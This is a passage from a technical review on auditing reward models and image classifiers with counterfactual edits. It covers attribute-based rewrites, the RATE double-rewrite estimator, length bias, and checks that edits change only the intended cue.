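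In the counterfactual, encouraging the student to cheat was enough to reverse the preference. The semifactual shows that the preference didn't depend on the precise revision advice, or at least not on that amount of it. Jiang and colleagues therefore call an attribute strongly relevant to a choice if rewriting the answer to change that attribute flips the preference, and weakly relevant otherwise.

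But a semifactual can also expose a fault. If the advice to copy from a friend had still won, the reward model would have preferred cheating to a vague but honest reply. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that semifactuals include two very different results. With the earlier scores of 2.1 for A and 1.6 for B, a worse version of A is a semifactual whether it scores 1.8 or 2.5, but at 2.5 the reward model has scored the worse answer above the original. An auditor should therefore keep the scores as well as the two labels.

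### How often the preference flips

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 150 comparisons from each of three human preference datasets. HH-RLHF-harmless and HH-RLHF-helpful contain short conversational answers, while answers in HelpSteer2 run to about 800 words. They used three small open reward models: two DeBERTa models with 0.4 billion parameters each (v1 and v2) and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. They compared the method with two baselines, Polyjuice and GPT-4o prompted to make random changes. Each method produced 15 versions of every answer.

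The table gives the share of comparisons in which at least one rewritten version flipped the preference. Word distance reflects how many words an edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and meaning distance compares numerical representations of the original and rewritten answers. Lower distances mean the rewrite is closer to the original.

| Collection | Method | Flip by editing the preferred answer | Flip by editing the rejected answer | Both | Word distance | Meaning distance |
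|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Polyjuice | 74% | 40% | 26% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Harmless | Random changes | 64% | 38% | 22% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Harmless | By attribute | 76% | 85% | 69% | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Helpful | Polyjuice | 97% | 14% | 13% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Helpful | Random changes | 84% | 23% | 21% | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Helpful | By attribute | 81% | 98% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2 | Random changes | 86% | 5% | 4% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
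| HelpSteer2 | By attribute | 83% | 39% | 33% | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Rewriting by attribute stayed closest to the original meaning in all three collections. It also produced many more flips overall, but almost all of that lead came from the rejected answers. Random changes usually damage a text, which is often enough to make a preferred answer lose but seldom makes a rejected one win. On the preferred answers in the helpful collection, Polyjuice found more flips than the attribute method. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to tell the rewriter whether to make an answer better or worse. It doesn't show how much the 15 attributes contribute, because neither baseline used GPT-4o with a simple instruction to make B better. Jiang and colleagues wanted grammatical rewrites but relied on GPT-4o to produce them and didn't measure fluency.

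They did test removing the instruction to centre changes on the listed words. Without it, the word distance in the harmless collection rose from 0.65 to 0.81. In the helpful collection, the share of comparisons with semifactuals for both answers fell from 74% to 13%. In the other 87%, all 15 rewrites of at least one answer flipped the preference, so that answer's rewrites couldn't show which attributes mattered more. This happened in about a quarter of the comparisons even with the instruction. A stricter version, which allowed changes only at the listed words, kept the rewrites closer to the originals, but the share of comparisons with flips for both answers in the harmless collection dropped from 68% to 49%.

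The method worked about as well when the reward model disagreed with the human label as when it agreed. An auditor can therefore use it on the model's mistakes, where an explanation is most useful.

### From single choices to a sensitivity profile

Thirty rewrites explain one choice. To describe a reward model in general, Jiang and colleagues compute a separate flip rate for each attribute over many comparisons. They drew 500 comparisons from each collection, kept those on which the three reward models agreed, and gave all three the same rewrites. The 15 flip rates form a profile of the model's sensitivities. Each model needs two profiles per collection, one for damaging preferred answers and one for improving rejected ones, because the two rank the attributes differently. Damaging a preferred answer on one attribute may often flip the choice, even if improving a rejected answer on the same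 attribute rarely does. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.49, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The profiles were consistent with a known difference between the models, which is that only v2 had trained on the harmless collection. When GPT-4o damaged preferred answers from that collection, v2 was most sensitive to harmlessness, avoidance of a direct answer, sensitivity and neutrality. Its ranking of the attributes correlated only weakly with those of v1 (0.16) and Pythia (0.10), which were more similar to each other (0.68). This is encouraging, but it is a single check and the difference in training was large.

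Differences in overall flip rate between models are harder to interpret. On rejected answers from HelpSteer2, Pythia had a higher flip rate than the other two models for every attribute. Pythia may be more sensitive, or it may give the two answers closer scores, which also raises the flip rate. Comparing the order of the attributes within each profile is safer, although the order can still vary between collections.

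### One comparison from start to finish

Jiang and colleagues also use the profiles to pick examples. For every comparison, they rank the attributes by how far each rewrite moved the score against the original preference, and choose the comparison whose rankings best match the model's profiles. For v2 on the harmless collection, they chose a question about betting on dog fights. The reward model preferred answer A to answer B, although A dodged the question with something like "What do you mean?"

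Three of the 15 rewrites of A flipped the preference. The rewrites for avoidance and harmlessness encouraged more talk about dog fights, and the one for relevance added unrelated material. The rewrite for sensitivity also lowered the score sharply, but A still won. In these four cases v2 behaved as its developers would want, but its score for A went up when GPT-4o made the answer disrespectful or added false information. Both of those rewrites are semifactuals, which the flip rate doesn't count.

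Five rewrites of B flipped the preference. Versions that argued against betting on dog fights scored higher, as they should. But the versions for avoidance and sensitivity also scored higher, although they added details about how to identify a winning dog, and one of these scored above A. This result is partly due to v2, which rewarded the harmful detail, and partly due to the rewriter, which added it. Making an answer "better" at not avoiding the question means answering it more directly, which improves answers to most prompts but not to a harmful one.

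Jiang and colleagues gave the same rewrites to two stronger reward models with 8 billion parameters, OffsetBias and Skywork. Both also scored B higher for the details about winning dogs. Skywork scored a version of A higher for offering help with harmful activities, and OffsetBias, like v2, scored a version of A higher for including the words "the hell".

They followed up this last result by comparing 110 evasive replies from the harmless collection with versions that included "the hell". Pythia preferred the rude version in 75% of pairs, v2 in 56%, v1 in 51%, OffsetBias in 30% and Skywork in 15%. A model that consistently penalised rudeness would be close to 0%. This is much better evidence than the dog-fight example, because the edit is tiny and the same in every pair. The 30 rewrites were mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

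### Attributes chosen in advance

An auditor can only find what the list of attributes covers. Jiang and colleagues made their list by showing GPT-4o pairs of answers with their scores, asking which attributes might explain the preferences, and adding attributes from earlier datasets. The resulting 15 attributes are sensible reasons to prefer an answer, but none concerns dialect or bulleted lists, so if a reward model favoured lists, an auditor might see only sensitivity to clarity. Jiang and colleagues recommend adapting the list to the data, but an auditor still has to think of a cue before adding it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, consider this impractical in many settings because a score can also depend on the reward model's architecture and training.

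The attributes are also broad. "Verbosity" covers both the number of relevant details and excessive length, which may move a score in opposite directions. He and colleagues instead use a trained model to generate free-form descriptions of possible causes. On three reward models, 38–48% of these explanations correctly predicted the direction of the score change both for adding the feature and for removing it, compared with 19–23% for Jiang and colleagues' method.

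Some of the difficulty comes from the rewriting prompt, which instructs GPT-4o to make A worse than B on one attribute but doesn't tell it to keep the others unchanged. An answer made less clear may therefore also become less correct. A later prompt, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), tells the model to strictly preserve everything else. The model may still change other attributes, which is why Reber and colleagues rewrite each answer twice to offset the side effects.

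### When the flip is correct

GPT-4o's task is to make the preferred answer worse, so a good reward model should often switch to preferring the other answer. In the chemistry example, it should score the answer that advises cheating below the alternative. A high flip rate for helpfulness or correctness may therefore show that the reward model is working well, and a low one can be a warning sign. For an attribute that should carry little weight, such as assertiveness, a low flip rate may be the good sign and a high one the warning.

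Pathmanathan and Huang object that counterfactuals mix justified flips with scoring errors. They count a flip as a failure only if a good answer is still good after the edit but now scores below a bad one, or a bad answer is still bad but now scores above a good one. They used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the edited answers were still good or bad. By this measure, prompting with attributes found failures among rejected answers but did poorly on preferred ones. They allowed only one attempt per example, so more attempts might have found more failures.

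The difficulty also affects Jiang and colleagues' comparison of v1 and v2 on a question about a phone number. Both models preferred an answer that withheld private information to one that tried to identify the number's owner. For v1, the five rewrites that lowered the score most all flipped the preference, including those for appropriateness, relevance and assertiveness. For v2, only two of the top five did, those for sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2's reasons were more trustworthy because they concerned privacy, while v1's concerned manner and helpfulness.

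That conclusion depends on what the task requires. If privacy should outweigh everything else, an answer that protects it should still score higher even when it is irrelevant or tactless, and v1's flips were errors. If the instructions to annotators also penalise irrelevant answers heavily, some of those flips may have been correct.

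## How large is a cue's average effect when the rewrites are imperfect?

When a rewrite flips a preference, the auditor learns that an attribute can decide one choice. A developer who is thinking about retraining a reward model also needs to know how much the attribute usually adds to the score. The obvious way to find out needs no rewriting. The auditor collects answers, labels each one as having or lacking the attribute, and subtracts one average from the other:

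naive estimate = (mean score of answers with the attribute) − (mean score of answers without it)

Reber and colleagues explain that this naive estimate is misleading because other features are correlated with the attribute. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length, at one point per 100 words. If the helpful answers in a collection average 300 words and the unhelpful ones 200, the naive estimate for helpfulness is 1.0, although helpfulness has no effect on the score.

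As with held-out test data, collecting more answers from the same source doesn't help. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a related result for panels of LLM judges. If quality and a nuisance feature such as formatting both affect the judges' scores, an auditor may not be able to tell the two apart from the scores alone, no matter how many there are. To separate them, someone has to change the feature deliberately and score the text again.

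### Three average effects

Besides the average treatment effect (ATE) from the first section, which covers all answers, Reber and colleagues use two narrower versions, whose abbreviations come from medical statistics:

ATT = E[r(x, answer with the attribute) − r(x, same answer without it)], over answers that already have the attribute

ATU = the same difference, over answers that lack it

The letters T and U stand for "treated" and "untreated". If p is the share of answers that have the attribute, the overall effect is the weighted average

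ATE = p · ATT + (1 − p) · ATU

The ATT and ATU can differ greatly. Suppose a quarter of the answers in a collection contain lists. These are mostly instructions, and the lists raise their scores by 0.8 on average (the ATT). The other answers are mostly opinions and condolences, and adding lists to them would raise their scores by 0 on average (the ATU). The average effect across all the answers, the ATE, is then 0.2. An auditor who fears that training will push a language model to put lists everywhere should look at the ATU, because the answers without lists are the ones that would change.

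Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to agree, and point out that human preferences are often asymmetric too. Jiang and colleagues computed two profiles for each reward model, which differed in a similar way.

### What a single rewrite adds

To estimate any of these effects, an auditor needs both versions of each answer, but the collection contains only one. Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o write the other. Their instruction for length is to make the answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". The single-rewrite estimate then compares each original with its rewrite:

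- if the original has the attribute: r(x, original) − r(x, rewrite without it)
- if the original lacks the attribute: r(x, rewrite with it) − r(x, original)

GPT-4o changes more than the attribute it is asked to change. When Reber and colleagues asked it to shorten film reviews, it also removed leftover HTML tags. It also corrects typos, tidies the formatting and makes the tone slightly more formal. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* calls ideal counterfactuals of text intractable and accepts such rewrites as approximations for training. The side effects are a bigger problem for measurement because they can change the score more than the attribute does.

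Suppose this polishing raises the score by b on average. If the original has the attribute, the polished version is the one without it, so the estimated effect is too low by b. If the original lacks the attribute, the polished version is the one with it, so the estimate is too high by b. These errors cancel in the ATE if both groups of answers are equally large and equally rough, but the ATT and ATU are wrong either way.

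### Rewriting the rewrite

RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, deals with the polish by applying it to both sides of the comparison. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to switch the attribute, then rewrites the result to switch it back. Call the original y, the rewrite y′ and the rewrite of the rewrite y″. The estimate for one answer is

- r(x, y″) − r(x, y′), if y has the attribute
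- r(x, y′) − r(x, y″), if y lacks it

In both cases the version with the attribute comes first. Averaging over the answers that have the attribute gives the ATT, averaging over the others gives the ATU, and the weighted average of the two gives the ATE. The original supplies the content and determines which group the answer belongs to, but its score doesn't appear in the formula.

Two film reviews from the paper show the difference. The attribute is whether a review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on a reward model's score. Reber and colleagues added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel. One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", while the other starts with "My girlfriend" and has no added typos.

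| | Review that starts with a vowel | Review that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| Score of the rewrite | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Score of the rewrite of the rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Single-rewrite estimate | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0.0 |
| Double-rewrite estimate | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |

The single-rewrite estimates average −1.0, which would suggest that the reward model penalises answers for starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite estimates average −0.05. The naive estimate is worst, at −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. GPT-4o corrected the typos when it changed "It was great" to "Great", and they stayed corrected when it changed the opening back. The typos therefore affect only the original's score, which RATE doesn't use.

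The other review shows the same thing on a smaller scale. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the review start with a vowel, then wrote "My ex-girlfriend" when it rewrote the review to start with a consonant again. Changing "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" is off-target, but both rewrites contain that change, so it cancels out in the comparison.

For an answer that has the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate minus the double-rewrite estimate equals r(x, y) − r(x, y″), the original's score minus the score of its twice-rewritten copy. Both texts have the attribute, so this difference measures how the off-target changes affected the score. In the review with typos, it is −2.0.

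### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide an answer into three parts. W is the attribute, either present or absent. Z stands for everything that a rewrite leaves alone, such as the topic and the language. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for everything that a rewrite may change by accident, such as grammar and punctuation. They then make two assumptions:

1. The off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether GPT-4o adds or removes the attribute, and whatever text it starts from, the new ξ comes from the same probability distribution.
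2. The off-target features add to the score without interacting with the attribute, so that r = r₁(x, W, Z) + r₂(x, ξ).

For an answer that has the attribute, the RATE estimate then becomes

r(x, y″) − r(x, y′) = [r₁(x, 1, Z) − r₁(x, 0, Z)] + [r₂(x, ξ″) − r₂(x, ξ′)]

The left bracket is the true effect. The right bracket averages zero because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution. This cancellation is the core of the paper's theorem. RATE's estimates of all three effects are correct on average if the scores are bounded, the answers are an independent random sample, and both kinds of answer occur. Their error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of answers halves it.

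The cancellation happens only in the average. For any one answer the right bracket can be large, so RATE can't replace the explanations of single choices in the previous section.

### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption about direction is the less safe of the two, since adding something to a text is often easier than removing it. He and colleagues had a language model grade plain rewrites from 1 to 10. Rewrites that added a feature averaged 9.38, and rewrites that removed one averaged 7.97. With a different grader, the averages were 9.44 and 8.43. These grades don't isolate off-target changes, but they make it doubtful that the two directions go wrong in the same way. He and colleagues' own method, which bases the edit on evidence, produced a much smaller gap (9.60 and 9.32).

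A second rewrite can't always restore what the first one removed. One answer in the RATE paper's samples summarises a conversation about treatments for anxiety. When asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make that more helpful, GPT-4o wrote a request for more details about the pills. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original answer 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. The double-rewrite estimate for this answer is therefore −0.007, which would mean that helpfulness slightly lowers the score, while the single-rewrite estimate is 0.117. The single-rewrite estimate is clearly closer to the truth here, because the content that GPT-4o removed was the helpful part.

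The paper prints eight randomly chosen samples for helpfulness, seven of which start from a helpful answer. In three of those seven, the version that GPT-4o had made helpful again scored lower than the deliberately unhelpful one. Seven answers are far too few to estimate an effect, but they suggest that RATE works better for attributes such as tone or an opening word than for attributes that depend on the information in the answer. RATE may well understate how much reward models value helpfulness.

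The assumption can also fail if the text drifts with each rewrite. Both rewrites should be equally polished, but the rewriter starts from a person's text the first time and from its own the second. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, compares the two situations. Rewriting produced a word-level edit distance of 0.602 for human text and 0.348 for machine-written text. That difference alone is harmless, because polished text needs fewer changes to end up in the same style. More worryingly, the machine-written texts still shrank, to 89% of their original length, compared with about 80% for the human texts. *ARB*'s instructions didn't target a single attribute, and GPT-4o may behave differently under RATE's. But if every rewrite shortens an answer, y″ will be shorter than y′, and a reward model that rewards length will score it lower for that reason.

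The assumption about interaction fails when the attribute's effect depends on how polished the text is. Suppose a list adds 1.0 to the score of a messy answer, because it helps organize the text, but only 0.2 to that of a tidy one. Both of RATE's rewrites are tidy, so the estimate will be about 0.2 even if most answers in the collection are messy. That may be the more useful number for a reward model that will score a language model's tidy answers, but it is wrong for one that scores text written by people. RATE does allow interactions with Z, so it can handle a case where a list raises the score of a recipe but lowers the score of a condolence message.

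Both assumptions also require that the attribute apply to the text. Reber and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes. After two rewrites, the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". When an answer was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until the researchers instructed it not to. The wording of the instruction also determines what the auditor measures. "More helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" are different attributes, so Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and adjusting the prompt until they change the intended attribute.

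### Tests with planted correlations

Nobody knows the true effect of an attribute on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues built tests in which they could predict whether a good estimate would change. They kept the models the same and changed the sets of answers so that the attribute was correlated with something else. A good estimate should stay the same as that correlation grows, because the model hasn't changed.

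The typo test extends the two-review example to a large set of film reviews. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that start with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since both turn a text into a number. A review's length should barely affect its sentiment score. Reber and colleagues drew about 9,000 film reviews in varying proportions to change how strongly length correlated with sentiment. The sets ranged from one in which half of the positive reviews were long to one in which all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose sharply with the correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate became slightly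 more negative as the correlation grew.

The last test estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. As helpful answers were made more likely to be complex, the naive estimate again grew. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite's estimate varied less.

These results are strong evidence against the naive estimate, which failed every time. The evidence for rewriting twice is narrower, because the single rewrite failed badly only in the typo test, where the planted feature was the kind of thing GPT-4o always corrects. The tests also don't show that RATE recovers the size of a real effect, since the right answer was zero in two of them and positive but of unknown size in the third. The helpfulness estimate could therefore be steady and still too low.

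### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared RATE with the naive estimate on several reward models that scored well on RewardBench. They expressed each effect in standard deviations to make models with different scales comparable. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment.

A preference for long answers is the best-known fault of reward models, so the result for length has attracted the most interest. Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement. Longer answers tend to contain more, and a reward model may score them higher for their content rather than their length. One of the models they tested, OffsetBias, was built to correct several biases of the earlier model FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, it improved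 on FsfairX by less than naive measurement suggests, partly because FsfairX had less bias to remove, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

Part of the gap between the two estimates may reflect the size of the change in length, which is a separate problem from polish. RATE treats length as either "long" or "short", and GPT-4o decides how much to add. In one printed sample, about why people shake their limbs after stretching, the longer version has about 120 words and the original about 70. If the long and short answers in the collection differ by more than that, the naive estimate will be larger even without any correlated features.

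*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the double rewrite to other models and still found a preference for length. A language model padded answers to 100 questions, then rewrote the padded versions back, and the two rewrites were compared. The padded version won 60.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This is consistent with Reber and colleagues, since a model can prefer the longer version fairly often by a small margin. The theorem covers only average scores, not win rates. Random off-target changes pull a win rate towards 50%, so without them the padded version could win more than 60.1% of the time.

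A systematic error could push the other way, because all the pairs start from a plain answer and any drift between the rewrites affects them in the same direction. The padding can also add content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, a ten-word answer about exercise grows to 41 words and now mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. A person might prefer the longer version for those details. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other studies that found a link between length and reward independent of quality. On balance, the naive method has probably exaggerated length bias, but some bias remains.

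### Other ways to separate the cue from the edit

RATE uses the rewriter's output as the control. Other researchers use a separate edit that leaves the attribute unchanged. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) studies systems that look up documents and rewrite them before a language model answers a question. To measure how much the presence of the correct answer in the rewritten text matters, the experimenters masked the answer in one copy and an unrelated phrase in another, then subtracted one effect from the other. Any disturbance from the mask itself occurs in both copies and cancels.

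Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every experiment with edited prompts needs a control of this kind. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. They recommend a paraphrase that alters the same share of the text as the edit under test, because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase grew from 5% to 60% of the text. With matched paraphrases as the control, only 5 of 120 tests from an earlier medical study remained significant.

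All of these experiments were on language models, and their lesson applies more to flip rates than to average scores, because erratic reactions to an edit mostly cancel in an average. In Yang and colleagues' data, changing a biography from male to female lowered a model's log-odds for "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, a clear and consistent bias. But the log-odds varied so widely between biographies that the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning can also hide a real effect by making the baseline too high.

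The auditor can also correct the estimate statistically. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem, that a text mixes the feature of interest with others, by adjusting for those other features after generating the texts. This avoids the second rewrite, but the auditor has to be able to measure the other features.

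A single edit is sometimes enough. Shin and Sala, who want to make a panel of judges less sensitive to surface features, compare originals directly with their rewrites after a program discards rewrites that fail to preserve the content. They show that the error stays small as long as the side effects are small compared with the effect of the features themselves. Some of their edits don't use a language model. A program can add markup or swap the order of two answers without changing any words, so there are no off-target changes to cancel. For cues this simple, an auditor should use a program instead of a rewriter.

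For other attributes, rewriting twice is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews in both directions, and an auditor can use the same rewrites to test every reward model. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a counterfactual, and that somebody has to read the rewrites and judge them. They also caution that an auditor can't tell from an effect on the score how a language model will behave after training on that score.

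## How can an auditor check that an edit tests only the intended cue?

An edited input can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the cue under test. The edit may exploit a quirk of one network, change several features together, or carry traces of the generator that produced it. It may also reveal one cue but miss a more important one. Each error needs its own check. The clearest way to test a check is with a planted cue, a spurious cue that researchers add to the training data so that they know what the audit should find.

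### Flips that work on only one network

The simplest measure of an editing method is its flip rate, the share of attempted edits that change the verdict. But adversarial noise would score close to 100%. Bender and colleagues therefore train a copy of the classifier to reproduce its outputs, starting from different random weights. They then run every edited image that flipped the original through the copy:

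non-adversarial rate = edits that flip both the classifier and the copy / edits that flip the classifier

An edit that exploits the original network's exact weights should fail on the copy, while an edit to a feature that both networks use should succeed.

Bender and colleagues compared four editing methods on a planted cue. They added a small copyright tag to the bottom right corner of face photos so that the tag correlated with smiling. They then trained two smile classifiers on the photos, a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. The last column of the table is the product of the two rates.

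| Classifier | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Attempts that flipped both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |
| ResNet-18 | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 94% |
| Vision transformer | ACE | 59.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| Vision transformer | DiME | 90.0% | 15.6% | 14% |
| Vision transformer | FastDiME | 75.0% | 10.7% | 8% |
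| Vision transformer | SCE | 66.5% | 63.9% | 42% |

On ResNet-18, DiME's flip rate was almost as high as SCE's, but only about one in eight of DiME's flips held on the copy. SCE's lead was much smaller on the vision transformer, where more than a third of its flips did not hold. The rates depend heavily on what the classifier has learned. For a smile classifier trained without the tag, at least 78% of every method's flips held, and ACE had the highest rate at 98%. An auditor therefore has to measure the rate again for each classifier.

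Bender and colleagues built both SCE and the benchmark, and the check may favour SCE. SCE finds its edits using the gradients of a distilled copy, so the edits have already transferred from one copy to the original before the check begins, and they will probably transfer to another copy too. A network trained separately on the original data, like the second age model in Ha and Bender's experiment, would be a more independent test. But that network might not have learned the same shortcut, in which case an edit that revealed a real cue would fail the test.

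The check can be too strict because a minimal edit stops just after the classifier's output flips, so a slight difference between the classifier and the copy can undo the flip even when the cue is real. It can also be too lenient because unrealistic textures, like those that SCE added to faces, can flip the outputs of both networks.

### Edits that change several things at once

An edit that flips both networks may still have changed the hair, the mouth and the background together. To measure this, Bender and colleagues need a list of features and a number for each. For faces they use a network that estimates 40 labelled attributes. They compare these numbers before and after the edit:

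sparsity = 1 − (average change in the other features / largest change)

Suppose an edit changes hair colour by 0.8 and three other features by 0.1 each. Its sparsity is 1 − 0.1/0.8, or about 88%. If all four features change equally, the sparsity is zero. In the copyright-tag test on ResNet-18, SCE scored 73% and DiME 4%, so in DiME's images the other features changed almost as much as the main one.

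Sparsity doesn't depend on which feature changed. An edit that alters only the wrong feature gets a perfect sparsity score, so an auditor has to confirm separately that the intended cue changed.

Tuning a method to raise its flip rate can make its edits less selective. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) used DVCE to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photos of the retina. With a strong penalty (0.7) on distance from the original image, 27% of the edits from diseased to healthy did not change the classification. At 0.3, 6% failed. At 0.2, the lesions usually disappeared completely, but the edits also heavily altered the blood vessels. The researchers chose 0.5 after inspecting the images.

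When the cue is supposed to be spurious, the edit must also leave the right answer unchanged. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) tested this with 34 people, most of whom agreed that the edited images still belonged to their original class, such as "cat".

In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) audited multimodal language models (MLLMs), which process both images and text, as judges of AI-edited photos. The cues included stickers, watermarks and changes in brightness. Whether such a cue matters depends on the instruction. For example, brightening a photo is irrelevant if the instruction was to add a hat, but it contradicts an instruction to darken the room.

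Huang and colleagues used other AI models to check whether each cue had damaged the requested edit. They measured how often these validators raised false alarms on images without any cue, and how often they missed real damage on images where the researchers had deliberately blurred or partly undone the requested edit. People also inspected 30 examples of each of the ten cues that altered the image, and answered "No", "Slightly" or "Yes" when asked whether the cue had changed the edit. Only "Yes" counted as a failure, which is a lenient standard if small changes in quality can change a score.

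Experts can judge whether an edit meant to change the right answer does so. Five ophthalmologists in the retinal study graded 20 real and 20 edited photos as healthy or diseased. They correctly graded 81% of the real photos and 78% of the edited ones, which suggests that the edits had added and removed recognisable signs of disease. But the sample was small, and the researchers had selected edited photos that more than five of the ten participants in an earlier test had mistaken for real ones.

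### Four checks on rewritten answers

A rewrite meant to add one attribute can also change the tone of an entire answer. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models add attributes to answers, such as ending with "Hope this helps!". They prompted the models to keep the length, style and tone, and to leave mistakes in place unless the attribute required a correction. They checked the rewrites for 17 attributes in four ways.

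They first used GPT-5 mini to check whether each rewrite contained the intended attribute. The share of rewrites judged to contain it ranged from 77.3% to 99.9% across attributes. The lowest figure was for "long, multi-sentence bullets or paragraphs", and every other attribute reached at least 91.8%.

To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answers as the versions without the attribute being tested. When that attribute was long bullets or paragraphs, 29.7% of the originals already had it, so rewriting raised the share with it by only 48 percentage points. If the attribute has the same effect on every answer, the measured effect would be about half the true one. An auditor can avoid this underestimate by checking both versions for the attribute and discarding pairs in which it didn't change.

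Wang and colleagues used three models from different companies to check whether the results depended on the rewriter. The changes in score for the same answers were positively correlated between every pair of rewriters. If only one model tended to tidy formatting, its results should have differed from the others'. This check can't detect an unintended change that all three models tend to make, such as correcting typos.

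GPT-5 mini used a rubric to check each pair for other changes. It scored the pairs from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the rewrite had changed only what the attribute required. Most pairs scored 9 or 10. However, GPT-5 mini was also one of the three rewriters, so it graded some of its own work and may have missed changes that it tends to make. A model that did none of the rewriting would be a better grader.

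Finally, one language model predicted from pairs of originals and rewrites which attribute had changed, and another compared the prediction with the true description. The two nearly always had essentially the same meaning. This check is useful because a side effect more conspicuous than the intended change would probably have appeared in the predictions. It is less likely to catch a faint change in tone that accompanies an obvious change in format. People can do the same check with images, as when they named glasses as the feature that StylEx had changed.

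### Traces of the generator

Wang and colleagues compared original answers with rewritten ones, so only the rewritten answers could carry traces of the rewriter. RATE rewrites twice so that both sides of the comparison carry these traces. With images, an auditor can similarly pass the original through the generator without changing the attribute. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, showed human viewers such reconstructions and edited images, and the viewers couldn't tell them apart.

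A network may detect traces of an edit that people can't see. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in the output of a generator they had built to audit diagnostic classifiers. The generator converts chest X-rays from one self-reported race to another. For each pair of groups, they collected 2,500 real X-rays from the target group and 2,500 converted ones. They trained a network on 80% of these images to tell real from converted, and tested it on a held-out 10%. All the X-rays came from healthy patients, so the network couldn't use signs of disease to tell them apart.

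The network's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random converted image as more likely to be converted than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The AUC was 0.51 to 0.52 when the generator processed the X-rays without changing the race, and 0.54 to 0.58 when it changed the race.

This network therefore found almost no trace of the generator, but the conversions were slightly detectable. Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to leftover features of the original group rather than to artefacts of the generator. An auditor should worry about both, because the diagnostic classifier could respond to either. The test set had only 500 images, and a larger one might reveal fainter traces.

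The converted images must also contain the intended change. Ma and colleagues trained networks to tell the groups apart in real X-rays, and the networks reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. When converted images replaced one group's real images, the AUCs fell to between 0.55 and 0.59, so the conversion had removed most of the signal that distinguished the groups.

Human viewers can find problems of a different kind. In the retinal study, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw sets of three photos, two real and one edited, and had to pick out the edited one. They were right 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. On images from an older method, the ophthalmologists were right about 90% of the time and the AI researchers 81%. (Three of the study's authors were among the participants.)

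The ophthalmologists did better with optical coherence tomography, which shows a cross-section of the retina. They spotted 66.7% of the scans that the generator had changed from diseased to normal. The edits filled cavities with suitable tissue but often failed to restore the normal thickness of the layers. The AI researchers did worse on these scans, so an auditor without medical training could easily miss the abnormal thickness.

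### Control edits with neutral text

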